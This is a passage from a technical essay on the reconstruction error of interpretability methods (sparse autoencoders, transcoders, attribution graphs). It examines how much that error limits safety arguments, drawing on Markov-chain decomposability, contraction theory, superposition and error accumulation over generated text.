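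Compute recovered gives a better idea of how much ability is lost, and researchers can also apply it to parameter decompositions. But a large network with a faulty reconstruction in one layer differs from a smaller network. It may lose a few abilities completely and keep others intact, and an average loss doesn't show which ones.

### How an error node makes a replacement model exact

Researchers can also add back the part that an explanation leaves out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt.

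Their features come from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Because it approximates the block's computation and not just an activation, it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP blocks produces a replacement model.

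To make the replacement model match the original on one prompt, the researchers:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record the output y of every MLP block at every token. They also record the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier token) and the scaling factors that the network uses to normalize its activations.
2. Calculate the output ŷ that the features give for the same block and token.
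3. Store the difference, e = y − ŷ, as a fixed vector. This is the error node.
4. Run the replacement model with the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors, adding e to ŷ at every block and token.

Since ŷ + e = y, each block now passes on exactly what the original block passed on, so the final output is identical.

The replacement model would match the original perfectly even if every feature were stuck at zero, because ŷ would then be zero and e would equal y. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

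An error node computed on one prompt makes the features match the original network on that prompt, but not on others. Suppose an MLP's output is a single number. On prompt P the original gives 10 and the features give 7, so the error node is 3. On prompt Q the original gives 4 and the features give 6. Adding the stored 3 gives 9, which is further from 4 than the features' 6 was. The correct error for Q is −2, but finding it requires running the original network on Q.

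Changing something on prompt P can also break the match. Suppose ablating one feature reduces the features' total from 7 to 2. With the error node fixed at 3, the model predicts 2 + 3 = 5. In the real network, the error may depend on the same earlier activity as the ablated feature. If it does, it could fall to 0, and the true answer would be 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further away. They tested their graphs by perturbing features and found that the effects in the original network generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

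An error node in the graph has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a reader can see which features it influenced but not what produced it.

Error nodes don't capture all of the unexplained computation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied the method to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They note that the direct effects in their graphs are exact only if the attention patterns and normalization factors are taken as given. The graphs therefore don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mattered mainly through its effect on attention.

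A harder test is to leave out the error nodes and run the replacement model by itself. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer model and a transcoder of 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. The team had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or gave its top token a probability above 80%, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

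### Scores for attribution graphs

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The scaled links give the probability of each step in a random walk backwards from the output. The completeness score is the chance that a single step avoids an error node, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the chance that the whole walk ends at the words of the prompt rather than at an error node.

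Shi and colleagues report the scores for the 18-layer model, comparing the cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, that had the same total number of features:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Even with the better transcoder, 39% of the influence on the output came through error nodes. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 comes more from shorter paths than from better explanations of each step. If each step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all with probability 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, the same estimate gives 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. Both estimates are close to the measured scores. Shortening the per-layer transcoders' paths to 2.3 steps while keeping their completeness at 0.78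 would raise their estimate to 0.56.

By the same arithmetic, a computation of ten steps at 80% each would have a replacement score of about 0.11. The score would be lowest for long chains of reasoning, which are among what safety researchers most want to understand.

Both scores describe the full graph, which is usually too large for a person to read. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune about nine-tenths of the nodes before studying a graph, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

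Newer results from Der and colleagues show that these scores can disagree with other measures. They compared three SAE designs by building graphs for 300 conversations, using SAEs at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A nested SAE, in which some features also have to reconstruct the average activation over a whole turn, had the highest completeness and replacement scores. But its reconstruction error on individual tokens was slightly worse than a standard SAE's, at 0.167 against 0.162.

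Der and colleagues also perturbed features to test whether the strength of each link predicted the real effect. The predictions got worse as conversations got longer, while both scores got better. They offer possible reasons for the rising scores but did not test them. Whatever the reason, a rising replacement score doesn't mean that the graph better predicts how the network would respond to a change.

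A simpler measure is the share of prompts for which researchers reach an explanation they find satisfying. In Anthropic's 2025 case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, this was about a quarter. Shi and colleagues note that the figure is the Anthropic researchers' own judgement, which those researchers called difficult to quantify. It also depends on which prompts they chose. Still, it is the only one of these measures that reflects whether anyone understood the result.

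### How much a wider dictionary helps

If the missing computation consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, a large enough dictionary would eliminate the error. Engels and colleagues examined this with SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with about 60 active features per token. Shi and colleagues give the curve that they fitted:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

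The width is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term is a constant, and the second shrinks as the dictionary grows:

| Width | Shrinking term | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.014 | 0.20 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider, from about 16,000 features to about a million, cuts the unexplained variance only from 0.31 to 0.22. Making it 16 times wider again brings this to 0.20, and reaching 0.19 would take about 850 million features. If the curve held indefinitely, the unexplained variance would level off at 0.186, and the typical error vector would still be about 43% (the square root of 0.186) as long as the activation, measured from the average activation.

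The constant is an extrapolated estimate of where the error would level off at widths that nobody has tried, and nobody has proved that the error can't go below it. A slowly falling curve can look flat over the range that researchers have measured. Leo Gao and colleagues also needed a constant to fit their SAE results, and they suspected that part of each activation has no sparse structure. As a check, they trained SAEs on random noise with the same number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the error fell roughly as width^(−0.04), compared with width^(−0.26) for real activations from GPT-2 small. At the slower rate, a dictionary 64 times wider reduces the error by only 15%. If activations contain a component like this noise, the fitted constant may really be a term that decreases very slowly.

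The constant also depends on the method and on how many features may be active at once. Without a limit on active features, a dictionary with a positive and a negative entry for every coordinate of the activation would reconstruct everything perfectly but explain nothing, because its "features" would just be the original numbers. Any floor therefore applies only at a stated level of sparsity. Even with the dictionary and the number of active features fixed, Engels and colleagues reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% when they searched harder for the best combination of features on each input.

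The geometric floor of d(d − m)/m from the previous section doesn't prove the constant either, because it doesn't apply to nonlinear methods such as SAEs. As Shi and colleagues point out, the width in the fitted curve is also the dictionary size researchers chose, and nobody knows how many features the network has.

### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. Across several hundred SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the predictions accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error vector and 70–95% of the variation in its squared length.

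They called the predictable part of the error vector "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied most closely, the linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. They proposed that linear error consists largely of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that much of the nonlinear error comes from mistakes the SAE introduces.

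Some evidence supports this. They trained new SAEs on each kind of error, starting from a case where the two were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error did only slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained against 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They also built artificial activations from known SAE features and added noise to either the activations or the reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method didn't work as expected when they tried something similar with random vectors instead of SAE features, so it seems to depend on details of how real features are arranged.

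Shi and colleagues add that being able to predict the error doesn't make it understandable. A researcher can estimate the error vector with a regression and still not know what it means.

Engels and colleagues found that adding either kind of error back to the SAE's reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. They also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones, so a second, larger SAE is not an independent check on what the first leaves out.

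Marks and colleagues obtained more direct evidence that the error matters. They built circuits out of SAE features for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and included the reconstruction error as an extra node. On subject–verb agreement, circuits of about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but the circuits the team interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the explanation in terms of features worked only with the uninterpreted error still in place.

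The experiment doesn't show why the error mattered. The error may have contained features the dictionary missed or a dense component that no sparse dictionary can represent, or removing it may have produced activations unlike any the later layers normally receive. The distinction matters less for a safety argument, because in each case a claim about the features alone doesn't cover the whole network.

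### Variance and effect

FVU treats all directions in the activation alike and measures only the variance along them, which can differ greatly from their effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a network had no function after the first token. Replacing its values with values from other inputs changed nothing. An ordinary SAE still had 593 features for this direction, while an SAE that Braun and colleagues had trained to preserve the network's output had 2.

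In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported the opposite case, a small component with a large effect, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in activation space that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, each with a positive weight.

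The vector for a concept such as rugby was the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about rugby", minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. Each concept vector was then split into the part that 16 of the J-space directions could reproduce and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

In the main test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the vector for the model's choice with the vector for another item, which had not been among its ten most likely answers. They counted a success when the new item reached the top five:

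| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-space directions for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

An SAE that missed the whole J-space part of these vectors but reproduced the rest perfectly would still explain about 93% of their variance. That would be an excellent result by the usual standard, but the SAE would have lost nearly everything that determined the model's answer in this test. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment didn't examine whether actual SAEs lose this component, so the example shows only that an SAE could lose it and still score well.

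The experiment has important limits. The researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so the test compares effects per unit of length, not the total effect of each part as it normally occurs. In the original vectors, the part outside the J-space is almost four times as long as the part inside it. The J-space directions are also defined by their effect on which words the model produces, which gives them an advantage in a test of naming things. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. The other 93% evidently does a lot that this test doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues had found no independent replication, which would be difficult because the model is proprietary.

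Even so, the result rules out using variance as a substitute for effect on behaviour. A bound on the size of the reconstruction error gives a bound on its effect only if we also know how strongly the network responds to errors in each direction.

### Choosing a measure for a claim

Each measure can support some claims, provided that certain details accompany it:

| Claim | Measure | Details needed |
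|---|---|---|
| The dictionary reproduces most of a layer's activity | FVU | The text, the number of active features and the exact formula |
| The network works almost as well with the reconstruction in place | Increase in loss, or compute recovered | All the losses, and the type of ablation |
| Known features account for most of the influence on one output | Completeness and replacement | What the graph holds fixed, the amount of pruning and the results of perturbation tests |
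| Researchers can usually explain what the network does | Share of prompts explained | How they chose the prompts and judged the explanations |
| The unexplained part cannot cause a particular harmful behaviour | Change in a score for that behaviour when the error is removed or altered | The largest change found as well as the average, and how hard anyone searched for a larger one |

Safety arguments usually depend on the claim in the last row, but none of the standard scores supports it. To test the claim, a researcher has to choose a score for the harmful behaviour, run the network with and without the reconstruction error, and compare the largest difference in that score, not the average, with the safety margin m. Even if the largest difference is well below m, it is only a lower bound on the error's possible effect, because untested inputs could produce a larger one.

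## How small errors grow or die out

Later layers can shrink, preserve or amplify an error, so a limit on the remainder at one layer doesn't by itself limit its effect on the output. Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem in nearly decomposable systems since the 1960s and found conditions under which weak coupling guarantees a small error, but neural networks don't necessarily meet those conditions.

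### Weak coupling in Markov chains

Much of the exact theory concerns Markov chains, which jump at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. These probabilities form a matrix P whose rows each add up to 1. In a nearly decomposable chain, the states fall into blocks, and jumps between blocks are rare.

Raising the matrix to the power k gives the probabilities after k jumps. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes how a chain with two blocks settles in the same two stages as Simon's building. The rows within each block become identical fairly soon, and all the rows of the matrix become identical much later. Once the rows for a group of states are identical, it no longer matters which of those states the chain started in.

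Ando and Simon wrote the matrix as A = A* + εC, where A* has no links between blocks and C contains the links that A* lacks. As Shpak, Stadler and colleagues describe it in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Ando and Simon's theorem guarantees that for any tolerance ξ, there is an ε small enough to keep the fast patterns of change in A within ξ of those in A*. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε for a particular system.

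Courtois related the accuracy to the coupling ε, to the blocks' conditioning (how sensitive they are to small changes), and to how far each block is from splitting into smaller ones. The last matters because a block that nearly splits in two settles slowly, perhaps no faster than the whole system. Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, gives the error of Courtois's method as O(ε) and notes that later methods improved this to higher powers of ε. O(ε) means that the error is at most Kε for some constant K once ε is small. Halving ε therefore halves the bound, but if K is 500, an ε of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.5.

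There are also bounds that one can compute cheaply for a given chain, and these can be loose even when the coupling is tiny. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, tested one on a standard example with eight states in three blocks. They define the degree of coupling as the largest total probability of leaving a block from any one state, which is 0.001 in this case. They then bounded the share of time the chain spends in each block in the long run:

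| Block | Lower bound | True share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.223 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.277 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The bound is exact for block 3, but it only puts block 1's share of the time between a sixth and more than a third. That range is wide because the chance of jumping from block 1 to block 2 is 0.0009 from two of block 1's states and 0.0003 from the third, and the low-compute method doesn't calculate how much time the chain spends in each of these states.

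A chain with only two blocks shows why such small uncertainties matter. If the chain leaves block 1 with probability a per step and block 2 with probability b, its long-run share of time in block 1 is b/(a + b). Dividing both a and b by a million leaves the share unchanged. If we know only that both lie between 0.0003 and 0.0009, the share could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The uncertainty in the share depends on how accurately we know the weak links relative to their own size, and a small ε doesn't improve that relative accuracy.

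This may also explain two apparently conflicting findings in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods* (1994). Under standard theory, these chains are very sensitive to small changes in their entries, but under a theory that accounts for their structure, they are usually well behaved. In the two-block chain, changing *a* by 0.0003 can change the share greatly, while changing *a* by 1% of its value changes the share by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

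Over a limited number of steps, the error has a simpler bound. Michel and Siegle (2025), in *Formal error bounds for the state space reduction of Markov chains*, compare a chain with a smaller one that approximates it. They measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. At each step, the error consists of the old error, carried forward by P, and a new error from the approximation. Since every row of P adds up to 1, carrying the old error forward can't make it larger. If the new error is never more than δ, then

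error after k steps ≤ initial error + kδ

Two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than 2 in total, so with δ = 0.001 the bound rules nothing out after 2,000 steps. It can also be well above the actual error much earlier. Michel and Siegle give an example with three states, two of which the smaller chain merges. The initial error and δ are both 0.25, so the bound after one step is 0.5, but the actual error has fallen to 0.09. The bound is too high because it adds every new error in full and doesn't account for old errors fading.

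### Parts that forget their starting state

To account for fading, we need to know how quickly errors fade. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) showed that results like Ando and Simon's hold for the long-run behaviour of a nonlinear economic model. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (Bousquet and Slotine, 2015) derived explicit bounds for a broad class of nonlinear systems.

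Their central assumption is that each part is contracting: if we start two copies of it in different states, the copies approach each other exponentially, at some rate β. Now suppose that one copy runs undisturbed while the other receives a disturbance of size at most d. In the simplest case, the distance R between them obeys

dR/dt ≤ −βR + d

When R is larger than d/β, the contraction outweighs the disturbance and R shrinks. The general result is

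R(t) ≤ χR(0)e^(−βt) + χd/β

The conditioning constant χ equals 1 if distances shrink steadily when measured in the ordinary way, and is larger if they shrink steadily only in some other coordinates. With χ = 1, β = 0.5 per second and d = 0.01, the disturbance eventually shifts the part by at most 0.02, however long the system runs.

In a system of coupled parts, however, the disturbance comes from the other parts and may grow as they drift. Suppose it is at most d + KR instead of d, again with χ = 1. The limit is then d/(β − K). If β = 1 and d = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for K = 0.5 and 1 for K = 0.9, and there is no limit for K = 1.

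For a whole system, Bousquet and Slotine separate the fast differences inside each part from the slow changes in the parts' averages. The separation holds if

ε × (χ_f/β_f) × (α_fx + (χ_g/β_g) × α_fy × α_gx) < 1

The subscript f refers to the fast differences and g to the slow averages. Of the three α's, α_fx measures how strongly the fast differences disturb themselves, α_fy measures how strongly the slow averages disturb the fast differences, and α_gx measures how strongly the fast differences disturb the slow averages. The product of α_fy and α_gx describes a feedback loop from fast to slow and back.

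Their example is a variation on Simon's building, with two floors of two rooms each. Someone has installed an air-conditioning system to equalize two rooms on different floors but swapped the thermostats, so it drives their temperatures further apart. The constants are β_f = 1/2, β_g = 1/4, α_fx = √2/4, α_fy = 3/4 and α_gx = √2/2, with both χ's equal to 1. The condition becomes ε × 7√2/2 < 1, so the critical coupling is √2/7, or about 0.20. (The paper also prints a general formula for the critical coupling that appears to be upside down, but the value follows from the condition above.)

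Bousquet and Slotine simulated the building from random starting temperatures. At half the critical coupling, it behaved as the separate descriptions predicted. At 2.5 times the critical coupling, it had several equilibria, which the approximation had not predicted, so its final state could depend on its starting temperatures. At 5 times, it was often unstable. The equations for the rooms on each floor were the same in all three cases, so studying a floor by itself would not have revealed the problem.

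Coupling below the critical value is sufficient for a system to behave well, but the system may still do so somewhat above it. To use this kind of theorem in a safety argument, however, one has to show that the coupling is below the critical value, which requires knowing β and the α's as well as ε.

Bousquet and Slotine also qualify Simon's second proposition, that in the long run each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In their analysis, weak coupling lets us replace the fast variables with the values they settle to, but each of those values may still affect the other parts separately. Summarizing a part by a single number, such as a group average, is justified only if the pattern of connections is also simple enough.

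### The layer-by-layer bound

Unlike these systems, a forward pass, which is one run of a network on one input, ends after a fixed number of layers. An error therefore can't grow forever, but the pass also has no equilibrium to return to. Training may or may not produce layers that make errors die out.

We can still follow the error from one layer to the next. Let h be what a layer really does and ĥ what the explanation says it does. Let x be the real activation entering the layer and x̂ the explanation's version. The error leaving the layer is the distance between h(x) and ĥ(x̂), which we can split at h(x̂):

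|h(x) − ĥ(x̂)| ≤ |h(x) − h(x̂)| + |h(x̂) − ĥ(x̂)|

The first term is the old error after the real layer has acted on it. If the layer never increases the distance between two activations by more than a factor g, called its gain, this term is at most g times the old error. The second term is the error that the explanation adds at this layer. Therefore

new error ≤ gain × old error + error added

The bound on the added error must hold at x̂, the slightly wrong activation, but researchers usually measure reconstruction error at the real activation x. Splitting the distance at ĥ(x) instead allows the argument to use errors measured at x, but g must then be the explanation's gain, not the network's. An argument that combines the network's gain with errors measured at real activations has a gap.

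If every layer has gain g and adds an error of at most a, starting from zero, the bound after N layers is a(1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1)). That equals Na when g is 1 and a(g^N − 1)/(g − 1) otherwise. With 0.01 added at each layer:

| Gain | After 20 layers | After 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 205 |
| 1.5 | 66 | 2.4 trillion |
| 1, with independent errors | 0.045 (typical) | 0.09 (typical) |

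When the gain is below 1, the bound never exceeds a/(1 − g), however deep the network is. This is the same result as d/β, with 1 − g as the rate of forgetting. When the gain is exactly 1, the bound grows linearly with depth, as Michel and Siegle's does with the number of steps. When the gain is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. This exponential growth is also the main difficulty for formal proofs about deep networks.

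The residual stream makes it harder for errors to die out in transformers. Each layer turns x into x + F(x), so an existing error passes through unchanged unless F cancels some of it. If F alone has a gain of 0.5, the best general bound on the layer's gain is 1.5.

A gain below 1 for every pair of activations would also be undesirable. Twenty layers with a gain of 0.9 would shrink the distance between any two activations to at most about 12% of its original value, including the distance between those for "send the payment" and "do not send the payment". A useful network has to keep such differences large enough to affect its output, so we can at most expect it to shrink errors of certain sizes or in certain directions.

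The last row of the table applies when the errors added at different layers are independent, so that they partly cancel and their typical total grows with the square root of the depth. Independence is doubtful for SAEs, given the predictable errors that Engels and colleagues found. The residual stream carries much of the same content through many layers, so SAEs at successive layers may well miss the same things and make errors in similar directions.

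### When an error changes the answer

An error in the final activation doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose the explanation gives token A a score of sA and every other token B a score of at most sB, and no score is wrong by more than η. The real score of A is at least sA − η, and that of B is at most sB + η. The real lead of A over B is therefore at least

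(sA − η) − (sB + η) = (sA − sB) − 2η

The explanation and the network agree on the top token whenever the explanation's top token leads the runner-up by more than twice the largest output error. If the lead is 0.5 and the largest error is 0.2, the same token leads by at least 0.1 in the network. If the largest error is 0.57, a different token may rank first in the network.

To use this condition, we have to convert an activation error into a score error. Ignoring the final normalization, each token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's direction, so an activation error of length e changes the score by at most e times the length of the direction. If the direction has length 2, an activation error of 0.2 can change the score by up to 0.4. Bounding the difference between two scores directly is usually better, because an error that raises both scores equally leaves the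 lead unchanged. The directions for "large" and "big", for example, may be similar, in which case an error changes both scores by similar amounts.

The condition covers only the top token. Most deployed models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they sometimes pick an unlikely one. An error of at most η in every score changes a token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2η), which is about 1.5 for η = 0.2. A token with a one-in-a-million chance according to the explanation would then have at most about a 1.5-in-a-million chance in the network.

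### How language models respond to reconstruction error

Because gain depends on an error's direction, researchers have tested whether models are more sensitive to SAE errors than to other changes of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). Researchers called the errors pathological because it looked as though SAEs tended to lose exactly the information the model used.

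Later work found a less worrying explanation for much of the gap. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, so many of them may have pointed in directions the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens with more realistic changes, such as the difference between two activations from unrelated texts. They measured the effect on the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

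At layer 6, SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the realistic changes. At other layers, the effects were generally closer than in Gurnee's comparison but varied considerably. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears in the follow-up work, which is slightly stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's results support.

For a safety argument, this is only partly reassuring. SAE errors may be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size, but realistic changes alter the predictions more than random ones do. Adding random noise in all directions will therefore probably underestimate the effect of reconstruction error.

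Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors to different lengths. As the errors grew, the effect usually stayed almost flat at first and then rose more or less steadily. Other researchers had found similar plateaus, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* mentions one hypothesis, that they help the model correct errors. On a plateau, the gain measured at the output is close to zero, which is the kind of damping that the contraction result requires.

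Extrapolating from the plateau would be risky, however. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs that other researchers had trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. When they stretched these SAEs' errors, the effect stayed low up to a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. If errors from several layers add up, their total may go beyond the plateau even if each error would be harmless alone.

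Changes that subtracted part of the original activation also had larger effects than changes that didn't. Jack Lindsey had similarly found in 2024 that ablating an SAE feature hurt a model much more than doubling the feature's strength. When a dictionary lacks a feature, the resulting error is a removal, so tests that only add noise may understate the feature's importance.

All these results concern GPT-2 small, an old model, and most are averages. Lee and Heimersheim caution that the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined. The experiments show that later layers often absorb small errors on ordinary text, but they don't establish a limit on how much an error can grow.

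### Noise between circuits that share dimensions

Plateaus would make sense if networks compute in superposition, because crosstalk would then disturb every layer even in normal operation, and a deep network would need some way to remove it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for features that are either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once.

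A set of features is ε-linearly represented if each feature has a direction along which its measured value is within ε of its true value on every input. This is stricter than the common requirement that some threshold separates "on" from "off", because that threshold may have almost no room on either side. If ε is small enough, the next layer can compute whether two features are both on, but it may be unable to if the features are only separable by a threshold.

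The basic operation in Hänni and colleagues' analysis is AND, which gives 1 if two features are both on and 0 otherwise. A neuron can compute it by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their method uses far fewer because each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are on. To check a particular pair, the network averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features, so that responses to other features add little to the result. Ignoring slowly growing factors, quadrupling the number of neurons halves the remaining error.

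The error is small after one layer but grows with depth. If both inputs to an AND are 1.01 instead of 1, the result is 1.02, so errors can double at each layer. Ignoring any new noise, an error that starts at 0.01 and keeps doubling reaches 0.32 after five layers and 0.64 after six, when "on" and "off" can no longer be reliably told apart.

To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes these as alternating with the layers that compute, and contrasts the design with Adler and Shavit's construction, which applies a threshold after each stage. With error correction, a network with d neurons per layer can imitate circuits of almost any depth with roughly d^1.5 features per layer.

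A simple correction step might turn every value below 0.25 into 0 and every value above 0.75 into 1, with a straight line in between. This removes errors smaller than 0.25 but doubles differences between values in the middle range. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1.5 and 0.01 added per layer, the error bound was 66 after 20 layers, but it is only about 0.21 after six. If a perfect correction step followed every sixth layer, the error would not exceed 0.21 at any depth.

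According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks can learn negative biases that suppress small accidental activations. This correction works only if the error stays under a threshold, and an attacker can alter the input so that many interfering features each become slightly active and together exceed it. The attacker can then use the corrupted activations to attack the next layer in the same way, so the errors accumulate.

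Averages can also hide failures on ordinary inputs. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can have an expected error rate below 10⁻²¹ per operation and still fail on most inputs, because it can perform an enormous number of operations. For example, if a layer computes a million ANDs and each is wrong on one in 100,000 inputs, about ten are wrong on a typical input. The paper also distinguishes reliability from robustness. Its reliability results assume that the set of active features is chosen independently of their directions, but an attacker who knows the directions will choose features that interfere.

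Whole circuits can share neurons too. A 2024 post sketched how to pack many small networks into one large network if only a few of them are in use at any time. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) found in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that the post's error calculations for networks with several layers were wrong, and that the errors blow up under the original scheme. The corrected construction requires each circuit to use only a small share of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects the same of basically any construction of this kind.

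The main source of error in *Circuits in Superposition 2* is signals from active circuits leaking into inactive ones. An inactive circuit that receives such a signal may begin to process it, and its output then disturbs other circuits at the next layer. One remedy proposed in the discussion of a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, is to spread the signal that indicates whether a circuit is on over more neurons, which reduces noise within the circuit. But the construction already uses six pairs of neurons per signal. Given the size of the network and the number of circuits, using more would make some circuits overlap in more than one neuron, which the error calculation does not allow.

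These constructions show that a network can control interference through many layers, but not that trained networks do so. *The Ball and the Box* points out that networks trained on similar tasks need not use the mechanisms theorists have constructed. Anyone relying on error correction in a real network therefore has to find it there and measure how large an error it can remove.

### Errors over generated text

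A forward pass has a limited number of layers, but a language model generating text runs once for every token, and each token it generates becomes part of its next input. This repetition is the equivalent of Simon's long run. An error too small to matter in a single pass can change one token, and from then on the network and the explanation are run on different texts.

Suppose we use the explanation and the real network to write separate continuations of the same prompt, with the same random numbers, so that they pick the same token whenever possible. If the chance that they diverge at any given token is p, the chance that they have diverged within n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

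| Chance per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9.5% |

An explanation that agrees with the network on 99.9% of tokens will therefore probably fail to reproduce a text of a few pages.

The error in the scores limits p. If no score is wrong by more than a small η, the odds of any group of tokens change by a factor of at most e^(2η). The group's probability changes most when the odds are even, and then by at most about η/2, so p is also at most about η/2. For this bound to keep p within 0.1% per token, no score can be wrong by more than about 0.002.

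The chance that the real network does something harmful is at most the chance that the explanation does, plus the chance that the two diverge, though a divergence need not be harmful. To guarantee that divergence adds no more than 0.1% to the chance of harm over 2,000 tokens, we need the chance of divergence to be below about one in 2 million per token, and the score error below about one in a million. The reconstruction errors of today's SAEs are far too large for that.

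A better guarantee would need differences to fade between the network's text and the text the explanation would have produced. The two texts may still end up with the same meaning if the first has "large" where the second has "big", but probably not if one answer begins with "Yes" and the other with "No". When a model acts as an agent, some of its actions, such as deleting a file, have consequences that no later token can undo. Bousquet and Slotine's result would apply only if differences reliably faded, and nothing in the way language models work guarantees this.

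The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly over the tokens. If the model always picks the top token, it can diverge from the explanation only where the explanation's top token leads by 2η or less. Suppose one token in a hundred has a lead that small, and each of these has a 10% chance of divergence. The average is still 0.1% per token, and the chance of divergence over 2,000 tokens is about 88%, but all of it comes from around 20 tokens. A researcher can find those tokens by looking for small leads and check whether the alternatives there would result in anything harmful.

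The usual measures of reconstruction error, loss recovered and KL divergence, don't capture how errors accumulate as a network generates text. Researchers normally calculate them on existing text, so the network receives the original preceding words at every token, even when it would have written different ones. To measure the long-run effect, researchers need to let the network write its own continuation with and without the reconstruction error, over the full length of the intended use, and compare how harmful the results are.

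## Proving a worst-case bound

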